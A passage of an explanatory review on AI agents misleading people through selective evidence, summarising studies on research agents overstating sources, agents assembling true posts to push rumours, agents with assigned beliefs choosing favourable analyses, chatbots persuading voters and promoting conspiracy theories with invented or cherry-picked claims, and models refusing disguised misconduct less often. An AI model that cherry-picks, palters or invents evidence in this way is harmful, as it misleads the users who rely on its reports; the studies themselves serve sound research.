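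In one of their examples, a report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach centred on Stable Diffusion, a well-known family of image generators. One of the cited papers, on the token-based model Emu3, reports that it beat the Stable Diffusion model SDXL in human evaluations. In the same paper's results table, Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test. The agent included the first result and omitted the second, much as a reviewer could choose among the 68 pain outcomes in the gabapentin trial.

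Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing by extracting a report's main conclusions and having two language-model agents search the documents it cites. One agent collects support for each conclusion, and the other collects exceptions and contrary results. Another model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

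They applied this to seven systems on four sets of research questions. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Citing more documents did not prevent smoothing, since Gemini drew on roughly two to five times as many as Luna or Sol. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still had one of the best scores, but Singha Roy and colleagues report that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing.

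Their score compares a report only with the documents it cites. A report that cited only the successful antidepressant trials and summarised them faithfully would score well.

A new document also has the most influence just before the agent writes its report. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the misleading documents were present from the start, 44.2% when they arrived midway, and 85.5% when they arrived immediately before writing, presumably because the agents did no further research that could have contradicted them. Five models had classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check it, so the agents were misled at least partly because they didn't check.

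### Arranging true statements on purpose

Hu and colleagues studied agents that deliberately selected and arranged truthful social media posts around 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The agents did not present any rumour as an established fact. Fourteen other language models then read the posts as if gathering news for a user and judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve of them accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs overall. Accepting a rumour counted as a mistake even if the rumour was true, because no single post established it.

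Some posts mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack, and others later reported his death. A model that received these posts concluded that he was the first person killed, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. It reported 92% confidence in its reading of the posts.

Using the full group of agents raised acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours to 77.0%, from 26.8% for a single agent given one prompt. All the agents assembling evidence ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and their posts misled models from other companies as well as OpenAI's.

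No people took part as receivers. People bring opinions, memories of the event and other sources of news, so these acceptance rates do not show how many human readers the same posts would mislead. The rates are more relevant to people who rely on an agent to read the news for them, because a misled agent can report its mistaken conclusion to them as a finding.

### Choosing among analyses of the same data

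An agent with a dataset can produce its own evidence by analysing the data in many ways and reporting the result it prefers. Statisticians call this p-hacking when researchers do it to obtain a significant result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and the same data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent read a short paragraph stating its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but was not told which result to report.

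The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results. It then chose one of its 100 analyses to report. There were twenty agents for each belief on each question, which gave 160 reports.

The agents' findings tended to favour their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times as large as the gap between the human teams.

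Agents with opposing beliefs about immigration got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged afterwards. In one case, two agents found almost the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence for its view, whereas the agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Agents on both sides also tended to report a final analysis that favoured their belief more than their average analysis in the final round did.

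An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field assessed a sample of 40. A majority of them passed 78% of the sample, though they often disagreed with one another. They saw only a summary of the analysis the agent reported and nothing about the other 99. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

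Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times. An anti-immigration viewpoint changed the agents' choice of methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues may have found an effect of belief because their agents had to choose a single result after seeing 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan first and could report many results. Software is a less likely explanation, since Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they repeated their experiment with Codex.

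Telling the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis had a large effect on one of the two that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and statistically significant. Even under the neutral instructions, about a fifth of its estimates were negative and significant, so there were plenty of genuine results for a one-sided report.

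*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests that more capable models may change their conclusions more under pressure, because a model that can find several reasonable ways to analyse the data can also identify which one gives the wanted answer. One advantage of agents over human analysts is that researchers can rerun them on altered versions of the data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses such reruns to detect and correct for this kind of selection.

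### How often models refuse

There seems to be no experiment that measures how many models will write a one-sided literature review when asked. The nearest is *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a broader test of research misconduct. It contains 270 scenarios covering ten kinds of problem, including fabrication, plagiarism, biased peer review and lack of transparency. In one scenario, a user's model performs well only with a particular random seed, and the user asks whether to report that result without mentioning the others.

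Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote versions of each scenario in which the misconduct was more or less obvious, and tested 16 models on them. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most obvious requests but only 28.3% of the most disguised, which read like ordinary requests for help with a table or a caption. Newer models generally refused more often, but they too refused less when the misconduct was disguised.

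A model would probably refuse a request for a one-sided review less often than these figures suggest. Debaters, lawyers and students have good reasons to ask for the best case for one side, and it is usually impossible to tell from the request whether the user will present the result as balanced. The test also used single requests, so it does not show how often an agent would refuse partway through a long search.

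### Scaling up to millions of documents

None of these experiments was the direct test of capability described earlier, which combines an assigned conclusion with a large pool of real documents. Xiao and Yu's collections held at most 29 short documents, and the literature-review comparison used about 100 articles and had no assigned conclusion.

Miao and colleagues came closest, with a pool of 100 analyses that each agent had produced itself. They also shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions from the shuffled data, but the gap between them was only 40% as large as with the real data.

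The claim that a system can search millions of documents and argue for almost any conclusion still depends on the earlier arithmetic, which assumes that the agent can find the favourable documents in the store. An agent that sticks to the wording of its first query, opens few pages and skips files will miss good evidence for its own side as well as the other. Low cost may make up for this, since someone could run a hundred analyses like Miao and colleagues' for about $168 and keep the best.

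Smoothing also makes it harder to mislead people with true statements alone. If an agent told to cherry-pick overstates its sources, a fact-checker can catch the overstatements by reading the cited documents.

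## Persuasion experiments and the number of claims

An agent that finds plenty of favourable evidence may still fail to change anyone's mind with it. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure how strongly people agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a written conversation, and report the effect in points relative to a control group. These experiments were designed to study persuasion in general, not cherry-picking, but several also counted the chatbots' factual claims. Chatbots that made more claims tended to persuade more.

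### Early comparisons between chatbots and people

Until 2025, language models seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, covering models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is not a detectable difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

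The average combines seven results from single messages, which give a model no chance to answer objections, with five from conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues took account of model, topic and format together, they found that, compared with people, the models did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five such differences from only 12 results. The analysis also ranked GPT-3 above the later GPT-4, and Hölbling and colleagues advise considerable caution about it.

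Two of the seven studies show how much the result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz with 1,242 American participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a partner, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human partners competing for £10 bonuses, both when promoting right answers and when promoting wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers were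 made up, such as a civilisation called the Shiamesh, so arguing for them would usually require false statements.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 language models, including the most advanced available in May 2025, on 707 political positions. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

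A 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model changed them by 2.9 points more. The researchers also varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant.

| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
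| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open-source models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, companies' own models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned eight instructions at random, and the instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective. They compared it with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. They caution that these techniques may work better when people use them. One possible reason is that a chatbot seems less empathetic.

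The figure for computation measures the effect of a model's size. It is less certain for commercial models, because the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among those models alone. Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the gap between them was larger than the 3.2 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to know which part of the training was responsible.

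The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. With this method, a small open-source model became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore may not need the largest models or the cooperation of the companies that own them. Training chatbots to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

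Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Some models received the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and others also received details such as age, education and party affiliation. No personalisation method added more than one point.

### More claims and lower accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

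The strength of the relationship between claim count and persuasion is uncertain. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but values from 0.09 to 0.99 were compatible with the data. In a broader analysis of all the experimental conditions, claim count accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

Accuracy fell in many of the conditions that raised persuasion. A model with web search checked all 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. Its claims were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate than the older version's.

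To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best methods, the researchers picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to about 16 accurate claims, compared with about five in the average conversation. The most persuasive chatbots therefore supplied more true as well as more false information, and either could have changed people's minds.

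Some evidence suggests that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader comparison, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

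If true claims persuade as well as false ones, a persuader who cherry-picks from a large store of evidence might lose little by avoiding falsehoods. These results only suggest that possibility, which Costello and colleagues tested more directly in an experiment with a truth constraint. A chatbot relying on memory may run short of true facts and start inventing them, whereas an agent with a search tool could look for more.

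### Election campaigns in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Science News reported that pro-Trump chatbots also moved Harris voters towards Trump.

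The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one participant in ten in those countries said afterwards that their voting intention had changed, compared with one in 25 in the US. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters responded more to information about candidates they knew less about.

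The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters who meet a chatbot unprepared might respond differently. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread uneven inaccuracies even when explicitly told to stay truthful. So researchers still have to check a chatbot's claims after instructing it to be truthful.

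### AI against expert persuaders

Most earlier studies compared AI with people who had no special skill at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with experts and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three were about ten UK policy positions and the fourth was about donations to charity.

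The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the policy experiments, an active control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed all the AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information.

There were five groups of human persuaders:

- **Random laypeople** were ordinary users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research.
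- **Selected laypeople** were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 Prolific users who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.
- **Coached elite debaters** were 43 of the same people after eight hours of coaching.
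- **Professional canvassers** came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

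AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasion was small enough to be chance. The AI's lead over debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The 6.0 comes from estimating the AI's effect separately in each experiment, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses a pooled estimate.

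### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the AI had to write at human length and speed. Its replies in that condition averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds.

The constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, with an estimated lead of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI, and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. Participants gave it ratings about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about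 half as much.

This experiment shows that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write in the time available. It doesn't show why, because the constraint made messages both shorter and slower, which also reduced the number of claims. Shorter messages leave less room to explain an argument, and a longer wait gives people more time to think of objections. Separating these effects would require further conditions, such as short messages without a delay or long messages with few claims.

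The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The coached debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or explained them more clearly, or perhaps the delay hurt the AI for some other reason.

The chat software also widened the gap in speed by preventing human persuaders from pasting text or starting to type while they waited for a reply. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated messages, but a real campaigner could paste from a prepared fact sheet, which might close some of the gap.

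### What the claim count explains

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average claim count with the average effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The claim count accounted for 89% of the variation among the 13 average effects (R² = 0.89). This figure does not show how well the claim count explains changes in any one person's views, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

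The effect rose with the logarithm of the claim count, so going from five claims to ten added about as much as going from 20 to 40. Later claims seem to add less than earlier ones. The constrained AI made 25 fewer claims and its effect was 4.2 points smaller, or about 0.17 points per claim. The earlier *Science* study, in which most conversations contained far fewer claims, found 0.3 points per claim.

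A close fit between the number of claims and persuasion across groups does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since the groups also differed in who was writing, how much they wrote and how fast. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, which suggests that length alone was not responsible. The *Science* study provides somewhat better evidence of cause because it assigned instructions at random. But telling a chatbot to use facts changes what it writes as well as how many claims it makes.

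The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, with an R² of 0.75. Participants seldom noticed when claims were false. The total number of claims may therefore matter more than how many are true, at least when people cannot check them.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might be more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each reason has different consequences for cherry-picking.

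Each claim might add a little support of its own. If so, a large store of evidence would directly help a persuader by providing new favourable facts to add.

Alternatively, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. In that case, a persuader who knew which argument would work could use it alone. The small effect of personalisation is some evidence against this explanation, though a model may be unable to predict from someone's age and politics which argument will convince them.

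People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging each argument. That would be a form of selection neglect, because a persuader with enough arguments to choose from can produce a long list whether or not the conclusion is true.

None of these experiments included a group that saw a fair selection of the evidence, so they cannot show how much of the change in opinion came from what the chatbots left out. The policy questions also had no agreed right answer to judge people's final opinions against.

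### Persuading people to donate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group had a conversation unrelated to politics. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

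Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The AI was instructed to describe the concrete results that individual donations achieve.

This experiment does not show that making more claims raises more money. Information-dense conversations are good at changing opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants did rate the AI higher on informing them, but they also rated it higher on every other technique in the questionnaire. People who felt convinced may have rated everything about the conversation more highly. The stakes were also low, so the result may not apply to larger or regular donations.

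### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. About a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained at follow-up, according to News Central TV.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the three policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's 1.5-point lead over them was still detectable.

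Even a small effect after so many months suggests that some people had changed their minds and were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about three in ten of the original participants did not respond to it. The researchers found no difference in response rates between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to a human, which makes it less likely that dropouts explain the AI's remaining lead.

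About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

These figures describe people who had one conversation about an issue, or at most a few. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same side many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

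## Persuasion experiments with accurate statements

The chatbots in those experiments mixed true claims with false ones, so their success does not show how well true statements persuade on their own. Costello and colleagues came closer to testing this by telling a model to stay truthful while it argued for conspiracy theories. The July 2026 version of their preprint covers four studies with 3,996 American adults.

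### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for both their belief and their doubt. A language model condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a model that argued for or against the theory, then asked them to rate their confidence again. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and in the first three studies the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes.

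The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained further to remove its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the researchers told the model to build the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. The third study used the standard model again but required it to be accurate.

| Study | Participants | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Accuracy of the case for | Accuracy of the case against |
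|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 14 | 12 | 70 | 79 |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 12 | 13 | 77 | 89 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 90 | 91 |

The accuracy scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. They come from an earlier version of the preprint, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which covered only these three studies.

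Without the truth constraint, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model promoted the theories just as readily as the altered one. In one conversation, the altered model told a participant that classified documents and independent laboratory tests supported the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant's rating of the theory rose from 49 to 99.

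In the first study, only 8% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the theory when the model argued for it, and only 16% moved at least 40 points away when it argued against it. The conversations also raised or lowered belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned.

The first two studies randomly assigned people to arguments for or against a theory, and the arguments left the two groups about 25 points apart. None of the studies had an active control, so they do not show exactly how much of that gap came from the arguments for the theory and how much from the arguments against it.

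### What changed when the model had to be truthful

The instructions in the third study no longer allowed the model to invent evidence, and required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The model's arguments for the theories became about as accurate as its arguments against them. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 10.98 points.

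Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to. For the earlier version of the preprint, Costello and colleagues reviewed 60 such conversations and found that the model often opened in favour of the theory, then argued against it once it began presenting accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points on average.

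For the overall average to be 4.55, the other 85.2% of conversations must have raised belief by nearly 8 points (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14 ≈ 4.6). That agrees with the July version, which reports that conversations in which the model complied had 64% of the standard model's effect. The earlier version says the effect fell by 67%, but the averages are consistent only if 67% is the share that remained. On these numbers, roughly two-fifths of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory, and the rest came from weaker persuasion when it did promote it.

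The 8-point figure matters more to someone who wants to mislead people, since they could rewrite the instructions or switch to a model that follows them more reliably. But the model probably gave up most often on the theories with the least true support, so the remaining conversations may concern theories that are easier to defend. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues compared those conversations only with ones in which the model argued against a theory it would have agreed to promote. Arguing for a theory was still about three points less effective than arguing against one (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1).

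The comparison between the second and third studies is weaker than the comparisons within each study, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. Participants averaged 59 years old in the second study and 48 in the third. The researchers also did not preregister a separate plan for the third study, and they label its results exploratory. However, if its participants had simply been harder to persuade, the arguments against the theories should also have been much less persuasive, and they were not.

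Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. When the model argued for a theory in these conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. Mostly accurate arguments can therefore accompany a large change in belief, but they may not have caused all of it, since the researchers did not assign conversations to be accurate. Conversations about theories with more true facts in their favour would tend to be both more accurate and more persuasive.

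### How far this tests cherry-picking

Costello and colleagues interpret the remaining effect as paltering. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place true claims side by side to imply something false. For example, a model arguing that several people plotted to kill President Kennedy could truthfully report that a committee of the US Congress reached this conclusion in 1979, but leave out that a panel of scientists later rejected the sound recording the committee had relied on.

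This reading of the result is plausible, but the third study was not a clean test. The fact-checking model still rated 5.9% of the claims supporting the theories as false. A typical conversation contained 10 to 20 checkable claims supporting the model's side, so there was roughly one false claim per conversation. One invented document could persuade someone more than all the accurate claims in the same conversation.

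The ratings also have limits. A claim counted as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100, so a rather doubtful claim could avoid being counted. The rater was Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a language model that searches the web. Its ratings generally match those of professional fact-checkers, though it may do worse on the obscure details that conspiracy theories often involve. It scored each claim separately, so the ratings measure the accuracy of individual statements but not what was left out.

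GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training and had no evidence store to search, so there was no pool of candidate evidence for measuring what it left out. Some of its persuasive effect may have come from confident wording or clear explanations. The study cannot separate these from cherry-picking because it had no group that saw a fair selection of the evidence.

A rise in belief is not always a mistake, either. Participants chose their own theories, including the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as examples of claims with little support, but acknowledge that some are true. Researchers would need an estimate of the full-record belief to know how far a participant had been misled about a disputed theory.

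### Newer models, refusals and social media posts

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4. These models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as the standard GPT-4o did, and the median conversation lasted almost ten minutes.

The instructions for all four allowed invention, so the truth constraint remains untested on any model newer than GPT-4o. A more capable model might produce more true facts that favour a theory, or arrange them better, in which case the constraint would protect people less. It might also be more likely to detect when the facts weigh against the theory.

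GPT-5.2 refused some requests to argue for a conspiracy theory. The main analysis grouped every conversation by its assigned side, so a refusal counted as a failure to persuade. This is the right way to estimate the effect of asking a model for such a conversation, but it does not show how persuasive the model is when it agrees. The researchers separated explicit refusals from replies that argued the opposite side, because only those replies gave the participant a counterargument.

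Refusals may also be less useful against cherry-picking, because a request for accurate facts that favour one side resembles the disguised requests that models refused less often in *SciIntBench*.

The fourth study also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote the post they would put on social media about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated each post's position from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). Costello and colleagues subtracted 50 from this rating and multiplied the result by the likelihood of sharing. A post rated 90 that its author was 50% likely to share would score 20, and a post rated 10 with the same likelihood of sharing would score −20. This gives more weight to people who would spread their new opinion. But the participants only imagined posting, and in real life they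 might hold back because of how a friend would react.

### Correcting the new beliefs

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one.

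In the first study, the correction lowered belief by about 18 points, leaving people about six points below where they had started. In the second, it lowered belief by about 15 points, to about three points below where they had started. The beliefs people formed in the conversations therefore still responded to some evidence.

Few people who meet a persuasive chatbot would get help this good, because the correction came within minutes from a system that had exact information about the persuader's statements and goal. Participants had also just learned that the AI had probably misled them, so some may have lowered their ratings out of distrust or because they thought the researchers expected them to.

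If every claim in a cherry-picked argument is true, a corrector would have to find the missing evidence and explain why it matters. The third study doesn't settle whether this works as well as rebutting false claims, because its participants received the same warning about false information even though most of the claims they had heard were accurate. The warning alone could have made them discount everything the model had told them.

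### Which side people rated more highly

The preprint is inconsistent about how participants rated the AI. According to the abstract and the discussion, people thought better of the model that promoted conspiracy theories, and the results of the first two studies support this. In the first study, participants rated the strength of that model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theories. They also said it told them more that they had not heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased.

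In the July version, the last paragraph of the results pools the studies and reports higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories. This and the abstract's statement could both be correct if the later studies reversed the pattern, but then the abstract's wording is too general. The safest reading is that the conspiracy-promoting model had higher ratings in the first two studies, when it was free to invent evidence. That finding does not show that a model limited to true statements would also be rated higher.

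Even in the first two studies, the ratings may partly reflect whether the model argued for or against participants' existing views. Participants had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the model arguing against those theories had to challenge their judgement from the start.

### Assistants that are always wrong

A person who uses the same assistant repeatedly might learn to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Participants answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right.

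In the first three experiments, language-model assistants advised students. On the first four questions, some students had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded students on the fifth question.

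| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to rely less on a bad assistant. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Trust was high at the start and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, but even then they could not tell why the assistant was wrong. They rated accidental error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

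This kind of feedback would offer little protection against cherry-picking, because nobody announces the right answer to a disputed question after each conversation. Someone who checked a cherry-picking assistant's individual statements would find them accurate and might trust it more. In a fourth experiment, a language model that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded people 90% of the time on the fifth, compared with 55% for one that had been right on half of them.

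#### How often the advisers misled without lying

Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues collected 3,563 conversations and had GPT-5.5 label what the advisers did in each. Only 51 conversations, or 1.4%, contained misleading statements without any false ones. When language models argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%.

The instructions explicitly allowed the adviser models to use false information, so they had little reason to avoid lying. The low figure therefore shows that an experiment that permits lying will contain very little paltering on its own, not that paltering is difficult or ineffective. This is why the truth constraint in Costello and colleagues' third study is valuable despite its flaws.

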